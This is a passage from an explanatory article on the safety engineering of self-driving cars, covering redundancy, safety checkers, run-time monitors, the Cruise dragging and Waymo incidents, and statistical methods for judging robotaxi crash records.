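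The selector bases its choice on the reported health of each component, which works well when a computer crashes. But if the main software is running normally and overlooks a pedestrian, every component still reports that it is healthy, and the selector does not switch. The main software also chooses the stopping place, so a mistake in its map can end up in the emergency path. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions assume a sufficient specification and full consideration of technical limits, which developers of learned components lack.

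### Redundancy and common causes

The usual way to keep a function working after a fault is to provide it twice. Suppose a car detects objects through two separate channels, one with cameras and one with lidar, and each misses an object once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million encounters.

If 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that also blinds the other channel, such as heavy spray from a lorry, the failures are no longer independent. Each channel misses an object in one encounter in 10,000, so both would miss it in about 5 encounters in a million. These common-cause failures make joint misses about 500 times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. A fleet that encounters a million objects a day would overlook about five a day instead of one every 100 days.

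| Design | Objects missed by every channel, per 100 million encounters |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 |
| Two channels, 5% of misses shared | About 500 |
| Three channels, the same 5% shared by all | About 500 |
| Two channels, each ten times as good, 5% shared | About 50 |
| Two channels, 0.5% shared | About 50 |

A third channel hardly helps if the shared cause also affects it. Cutting the shared misses from 5% to 0.5% helps as much as making both channels ten times as reliable.

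The benefit also depends on how the car combines the channels, and Cheng and colleagues list several rules for this. If the car reacts whenever either channel reports an object, it misses only what both miss, but it reacts to the false alarms of both. If it reacts only when both agree, it has far fewer false alarms but misses an object about twice in 10,000 encounters, which is worse than using one channel alone. With three channels, the car can follow the majority. False alarms matter because sudden braking is also dangerous, which was Uber's reason for delaying the brakes in Tempe.

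In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the best-known test of whether separate designs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. As a result, more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

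Neural networks seem to have the same problem. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that image-recognition networks tended to get the same images wrong, whatever their architecture. More encouragingly, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found in 2021 that networks' errors became less correlated as their training methods differed more. These experiments used ordinary photographs, but they suggest that two networks in a car would offer little protection against a gap in their training images if both learned from the same ones. If the training set contains hardly any people under umbrellas, both will probably miss the man in the earlier example.

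Different types of sensor are more likely to fail independently, because they measure different things. Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, which supplies its own light. But both rely on light, so thick fog can affect them at the same time. Radar would still work, but it gives a much coarser picture of an object's shape.

Companies rarely publish how often their sensors miss the same object, and this is hard to measure. Developers who label their recordings using the car's own cameras and lidar will have no label for an object that both missed, so they would count no joint misses, however many there were. They need another source for comparison, such as a roadside camera.

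Separate sensors are also of limited use if one program combines their readings and misjudges them, as happened in Tempe. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding redundancy outside the car, such as a traffic light that also transmits its colour by radio. This would help when low sun hides the lamp, but a power cut could disable both the lamp and the transmitter.

### Checking a learned planner

Engineers can supervise a learned planner with a simpler program that they can read and verify, instead of building a second learned planner. If the planner proposes a path that breaks a rule, this program rejects it.

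The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. One of the rules sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car meanwhile accelerates until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The distance has to be long enough that the cars still don't touch:

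d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

In this formula, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, and b_r is its minimum braking afterwards. b_f is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4. The front car can brake at 8.

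1. While it responds, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4), or about 55.1 metres, to stop.
3. The front car needs 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

At this speed, 40 metres is a two-second gap, also a common rule of thumb for human drivers. If the gap shrinks, for instance because another car cuts in, the rear car has to brake until the gap is long enough again. Engineers can prove that a car following the rule will not hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold.

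But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance would be only 13 metres. If a wet road limited its braking to 3, the minimum would be 59 metres, and a checker that still assumed 4 would approve a gap 19 metres too short.

The proof also fails if perception is wrong. Suppose the front car is travelling at 10 metres per second, but the perception software reports 20. The correct minimum distance is 59 metres, but the checker requires only 40 and approves a gap of 45. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can and the rear car behaves as the formula assumes, the rear car hits it at about 38 km/h. If the perception software does not detect the front car, the checker has no distance to calculate and approves any speed.

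A checker like this protects against bad planning. It needs its own sensors to protect against bad perception as well. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off in its test cars, had its own radar and could have acted as an independent check.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can also add run-time monitors, which are programs that check the other components while the car is driving. For conventional software, a monitor follows written rules to detect faults such as a crashed program or a temporary hardware error. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains why errors are harder to detect in a learned component such as a neural network. The network assigns a probability to each answer, but when conditions differ from its training data, it can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. The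 monitor has no written rule that would identify the answer as wrong.

Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of trouble. One method runs the network many times on the same image, each time with some neurons switched off at random. If 90 of 100 runs agree, the monitor treats the answer as 90% certain. The repetition takes time. Mohseni and colleagues cite a version for a steering network that needed 128 runs, which would take 0.64 seconds at 5 milliseconds a run. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time.

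Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that doesn't need repeated runs. It stores the patterns of neurons that switched on and off for the training images, and on the road it rejects any answer whose pattern it has not stored. Another monitor checks for changes in the mix of object types the network has recently reported. This can reveal that the car has entered unfamiliar surroundings, but not which of the network's answers is wrong. Developers can also train a network to give no answer when it is uncertain. It then makes fewer mistakes, but the car needs something else to rely on whenever the network abstains.

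Such monitors work better when the input is very different from the training data. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, tests how well various methods distinguish unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. Shown one of each at random, one of the stronger methods picked out the unfamiliar photograph about 96% of the time when it was very different from the training images. This fell to about 78% when it was similar to them, where guessing would achieve 50%. The benchmark doesn't use driving scenes, but many dangerous surprises on the road, such as a child in a cardboard robot costume, look much like other things the network has seen.

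False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of ordinary ones. At ten images a second, the car processes 36,000 images an hour, and the monitor raises about 360 false alarms. If 50 images an hour show something unfamiliar, it flags about 48 of them, so 88% of its alarms are false. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but false alarms can persist from one image to the next, as misses do. Developers can also choose a milder response, because a car that only slows down a little can tolerate many more false alarms than one that makes an emergency stop.

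A car can more easily detect that it is leaving its operational design domain when the relevant condition is directly measurable. For example, it can compare its position with the boundary of its service area, or its rain sensor's reading with a limit. Deep water is harder to detect, as the San Antonio flood showed. Koopman and Widen add that the car needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out of its domain at short notice.

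### The minimal risk condition

When a part fails and a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it usually stops. Engineers call the stable state it seeks a minimal risk condition, but the name is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. According to Stolte and colleagues, a 2021 draft of ISO 21448 treats the minimal risk condition as the same thing as a safe state, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues prefer the distinction because a car can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose more risk than people accept.

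Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' malfunctions by how much driving ability remained. An engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator lists five degraded states.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
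| 3 | A malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from high-risk places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

State 1 is fail-operational and state 2 can be fail-degraded. The others are fail-safe only if the car stops somewhere safe, and the more serious the malfunction, the fewer places it can stop. A car in state 5 could stop in a lane of fast traffic.

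After a collision, Cruise's cars followed a separate procedure. The software estimated how serious the collision was, partly from which side of the car had been hit, and then chose either an emergency stop or a stop in the outermost lane.

### The pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The following timeline comes from the reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, and from Koopman, who combined Exponent's findings with those of Cruise's lawyers.

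| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps onto the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed it |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without having braked |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
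| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with a wheel and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

The Cruise car tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its software only considered whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. It calculated that, to avoid her, the car would have had to command braking by the moment she landed. Koopman is more critical, because the car took another half a second to brake and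 had earlier accelerated towards a person on a crosswalk, although California requires drivers to slow down in that situation.

The dragging is a clearer failure, because the car had already stopped. Exponent traced it through the following steps:

1. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar, which could see only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and concluded that the collision was on its side.
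2. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe and chose to stop in the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software therefore rejected the place where it was standing and drove on to find another.

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The map error and the rule about side collisions are both plausible faults under the broader 2004 definition.

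Although other sensors had lost the woman, a wide-angle camera on the left of the car showed her feet and lower legs until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, and the program that judged the collision depended on lidar tracking. The car did not use this second source of information about her position to decide whether to move.

The car stopped because of a monitor unrelated to pedestrian detection. The woman's legs interfered with the left rear wheel, so it no longer turned at the same rate as the others. The software treated this as a vehicle fault and entered a degraded state. Without this response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

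Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and saw that it was already pulling over. If the car had stayed still for only about three more seconds, a person could have seen the scene before it moved. Koopman recommends waiting like this after any collision. He also argues that no car should move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath it. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

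There are reasons to move a car out of traffic, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's design. But a collision with what may be a pedestrian is likely to block the street anyway, so waiting for a remote assistant adds little disruption. Requiring a remote assistant's permission before every other difficult manoeuvre would add more.

Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but in most of the meetings nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated, found that staff played or tried to play the full video at these meetings, but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm did not find that Cruise staff had meant to mislead anyone. California suspended the company's driverless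 permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### The same mistake twice in Phoenix

Cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share its faults. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of its odd angle to the tow truck, and in February 2024 it recalled the software in 444 cars.

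Both cars made predictions with the same software, so a second collision was quite likely once another car met the same pickup truck. If a loose connector had caused the first collision, a second would have been very unlikely. A spare computer running the same software would not have helped. A distance rule like Mobileye's might have helped if it used the pickup's measured position and speed instead of the software's prediction of where the pickup was heading.

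Risk estimates for a fleet have to account for the possibility that many cars fail at once. Suppose that each of 400 cars has a one in 10,000 chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. The expected number of mistakes is 0.04 a day, whether or not the cars fail independently. If they fail independently, two or more cars make the mistake on the same day about once every three and a half years. If they make it only when an unusual event causes all of them to fail together, all 400 make it on the same day about once every 27 years. A fleet's average failure rate therefore isn't enough to estimate how many ambulances its cars might block at once.

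### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped at about the same time. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

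The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited in traffic that was already congested.

Suppose ten remote operators each need 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. If 300 cars each send a request over five minutes, at a steady rate of 60 a minute, the operators will have answered only half of them by the end. The last car will wait five minutes, probably at a junction with other vehicles behind it. If the same 300 requests arrived over an hour, hardly any car would wait. A company that calculates from its ordinary traffic that ten operators are plenty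 is assuming that the cars run into difficulties independently.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it reports that they worked well in smaller outages. Having a person check the software's conclusions is a form of redundancy. But the whole fleet relied on the same group of people, and one power cut made many cars need them at once.

The outage may also have affected the cars' connection to their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and warned that robotaxis could lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. More staff or fewer requests would shorten a backlog, but a car without a connection has to decide what to do, or at least get out of the way, without help. Waymo has not published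 how many cars stopped, how long they waited or how many had lost their connection, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

Some of the robotaxis blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggested that somebody might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Each car may have had a defensible reason to stop, since a stationary car at a dark junction is unlikely to hit anybody. Stolte and colleagues warn that engineers must consider the neighbouring systems to judge whether a state is safe. Here, those systems included dozens of other vehicles, some of them robotaxis that had stopped for the same reason.

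City officials urged people to stay off the streets so that emergency services could get through. Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Pulling over and parking is a better minimal risk condition than stopping at a junction, but it only works this way if the company can reach its cars. A car could also have a built-in rule to follow when it has no connection. For example, if nobody has answered after 30 seconds, it could turn off the main road where the way is clear and park.

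Waymo's main change is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for human confirmation, but it also removes a human check from some unusual situations. During the outage, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop has to notice the officer and follow their hand signals. Sending information to the whole fleet could also introduce a new common cause of failure. If Waymo wrongly told its cars that the traffic lights in a district were out, they could all make the same mistake at once.

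## Measuring safety from miles driven and tests

A good backup should make harm rarer, but someone still has to measure how rare it is. The classical targets seem a natural starting point: a billion flight hours per catastrophic failure condition in large aircraft, and 100 million hours per hardware violation of an ASIL D safety goal in cars.

Engineers mostly show by calculation that they meet these targets. They use the failure rates of each chip, valve and connector to calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures should occur. Programming mistakes have no failure rate, so both industries control them by developing software rigorously. The calculation also excludes perception mistakes, because no part has failed. Suppose a car's computer has a dangerous breakdown once in 200 million hours, but the car overlooks and hits a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. The car would meet the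 ASIL D hardware target even though it hit pedestrians 2,000 times as often as its computer had a dangerous breakdown.

A measure that includes perception has to count what happens to people, such as injuries or deaths per mile.

### How many miles without a death

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If F is the same for every mile and the miles don't affect one another, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. For a confidence level C, engineers choose n so that a car with death rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

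n = −ln(1 − C) / F

To show with 95% confidence that a car meets a target death rate, it has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate without a single death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that this would take 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. NHTSA has since put the US rate at similar levels, about 1.2 for 2024 and, in an early estimate, about 1.1 for 2025, which would require 250 million and 272 million miles.

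A test that includes some deaths has to be much longer. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. Showing that a car meets the target borrowed from aircraft practice, 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per hour, would take 300 million hours without a fatal crash, or 9 billion miles at 30 mph.

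No company can drive such distances before it launches a service. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year its public service began there. At the rate of human drivers in the study, about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, a car would have a 90% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. Waymo's driverless crash record could therefore show almost nothing about the cars' safety when the service began.

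### What a clean record predicts

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London asked what can be inferred about future failures from a period without any. Suppose an assessor has no other evidence and initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the assessor weights each possible rate λ by e^(−λt), the chance of no failures in t hours at that rate. Averaging the chance of another s hours without a failure over these weights gives t / (t + s), which is one half when s equals t.

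A system that has run for a year without failing thus has an even chance of running for another year without failing. It would need 19 failure-free years for a 95% chance of another. An aircraft computer would need a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, for an even chance of surviving the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded only that engineers can't demonstrate such reliability by testing alone, not that they can't build a computer that reliable.

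After 275 million miles without a death, a car would have a 75% chance of driving another 92 million without one, the average distance between deaths for human drivers in 2013. This 75% is a different measure from the 95% confidence in the earlier calculation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence describes how hard the test would be for an unsafe car to pass, not the probability that this particular car is safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to state what they believed before the test.

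### Combining miles with earlier evidence

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When the results include few or no deaths, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and an arbitrary choice can make the estimate too low. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

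Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that it is exactly 100 times as safe and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than they are. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous can still drive a long way without a death. The calculation is then as follows:

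1. Before the test, the odds that the car is the safe one are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence, they have to be 19 to 1.
2. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(Dn), where D is the difference between the two death rates, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.
3. The odds have to grow by 19/9, or about 2.11, whose natural logarithm is 0.747.
4. Dividing 0.747 by D gives about 69 million miles.

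This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor is 10% confident beforehand, the odds must grow by a factor of 171, which Zhao and colleagues find takes 476 million miles. At 50% confidence, the same formula gives 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical result.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the 90%, which has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of dangerous faults. They see the best prospects in simple safety channels that don't depend on machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. There is hardly any history of similar systems for a large network that both perceives and plans.

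A death during the test also greatly increases the miles this method requires. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the classical calculation rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The increase is larger because, under the least favourable prior, a safe car is now almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not the safe one. An assessor who could rule out a car that good would need fewer miles.

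### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported.

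The comparison is based on the number of crashed vehicles rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records crashes the second way, so comparing its rate with crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
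|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

*Crashed vehicles per million miles. The intervals follow from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages and treat the benchmark as exact.*

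The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 predicted from the benchmark, and three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58. The interval in the last row is wide because there were only three such crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with a benchmark of 404, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

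The results resemble those of an earlier, peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo. According to Waymo's summary, they found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions over 56.7 million miles.

Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which American car insurers fund, read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. In a preprint they have submitted to a journal, they removed duplicates and incidents that were irrelevant or impossible to judge, which left 736 for all companies, and classed 22% of these as reportable or possibly reportable.

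Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Waymo's cars had 14 crashes with known injuries, 81% fewer per mile than human drivers, with an interval of 68 to 89%. Teoh and colleagues could not determine whether anyone was hurt in another seven crashes. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

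### How much the benchmark matters

Most criticism of these results concerns the human benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%.

The choice of area can change a benchmark considerably. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate calculated by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and the years also differ. But Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the dense districts where its cars operate, whereas the IIHS rate covers a whole urban region that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the driving its cars do, but it depends on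 a model of how risk varies across the city. Applying Waymo's correction to the IIHS rate raises it to about 1.87. Waymo's current rate in the city, 0.67, is 64% below even this lower benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in all crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller figure. The IIHS data support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, which would be expected if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, the reduction in San Francisco was about 76%. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

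A more serious weakness of the IIHS study is that people may drive more on fast roads than Waymo's cars do, so it may compare different kinds of driving. Even excluding freeways, 37% of the human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits of 45 mph or more, against 6% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because the available mileage data don't show how far either group drove at each speed limit.

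Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a car "safe". In the earlier worked example, leaving out drunk and distracted drivers lowered the human crash rate by a quarter. If the benchmark fell by the same proportion, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 76%, or 65% if the correction for unreported crashes were also removed.

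The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. But Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparisons with the average human fleet mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

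Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. Nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 25 of their crashes damaged only property. If crashes with empty cars had hurt people as often as those with occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes, counting the seven uncertain ones. The rate would still be about 60% below the human rate. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

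Waymo also publishes its own mileage, and the IIHS study uses those figures. Two of the study's three authors had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But federal rules require the crash reports, and Waymo lets other researchers download its data. The 82% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the lower injury rate on city streets. The interval of 79 to 85% greatly understates the uncertainty in the exact percentage, because it covers only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the benchmark. The result does not extend to freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

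### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough to establish a difference from human drivers in the areas where they operate. At least two fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another driver hit him and fled, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on Tucson.com.

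The IIHS data provide a better comparison for these deaths than the national rate, which would be misleading because it counts people killed and includes rural roads and motorways. On city streets, excluding freeways, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six drivers would be involved in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

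Waymo's two fatal crashes are fewer than the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. So the record is encouraging but doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars reduce deaths.

In both crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo car. The human figure also includes many drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. Leaving out the two Waymo crashes would be fair only if those drivers' crashes were left out too, which would require someone to assign fault in thousands of crashes.

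The results for serious injuries make it more likely that Waymo's cars also reduce deaths, since many fatal crashes are severe versions of crashes that injure people. But the proportion of crashes that are severe may differ between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars don't drive drunk or speed through junctions, which should prevent many fatal crashes, but an unusual software error could cause fatal crashes of a kind that human drivers rarely have.

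### Other operators and Tesla

Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies release little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. They counted 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, nearly all in 2023, but without reliable mileage nobody can tell whether that number is high or low. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of these crashes (22%), compared with ten (16%) for Waymo. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance.

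An operator with a small fleet can't prove much, even if it publishes everything. Suppose a new operator has driven a million miles without an injury crash. Human drivers who average 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would have a 22% chance of doing the same. Their chance of driving 2 million miles without one is 5%, so an operator could make a first claim about injuries fairly early.

Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving in private cars, where a person supervises the software, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. In late 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with the software in use, against about 700,000 for the average American driver. If the software made a mistake that would cause a major collision once every 10,000 miles, and drivers caught 99.8% of these mistakes, there would be one major collision every 5 million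 miles. Without a driver, the same software would have one every 10,000 miles.

Real drivers may catch more or fewer mistakes than this, and the collision figure alone cannot show how many. The comparison also has the usual problems of road type and newer cars. To judge Tesla's robotaxis, outsiders would need the mileage and crashes of cars with no supervisor on board, separated by city and road type. They would also need readable crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had removed information from nearly all the descriptions in the federal data and blacked out some completely.

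### When the software changes between miles

The miles formula assumes that the car stays the same, but companies update their software throughout the year. Waymo's 271 million miles combine data from many releases. Waymo defends this by pointing out that studies of automatic braking also combine different makers' systems, and that splitting the data into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Both points are reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but a passenger today wants to know how safe the current release is.

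The overall results have changed little as the fleet has grown. After 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 83% fewer with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with any injury. The latest figures are 95%, 82% and 82%. The most recent 100 million miles must therefore have been about as safe as the earlier ones. This is some evidence that Waymo's way of approving releases works, but it doesn't guarantee that the next release will be safe.

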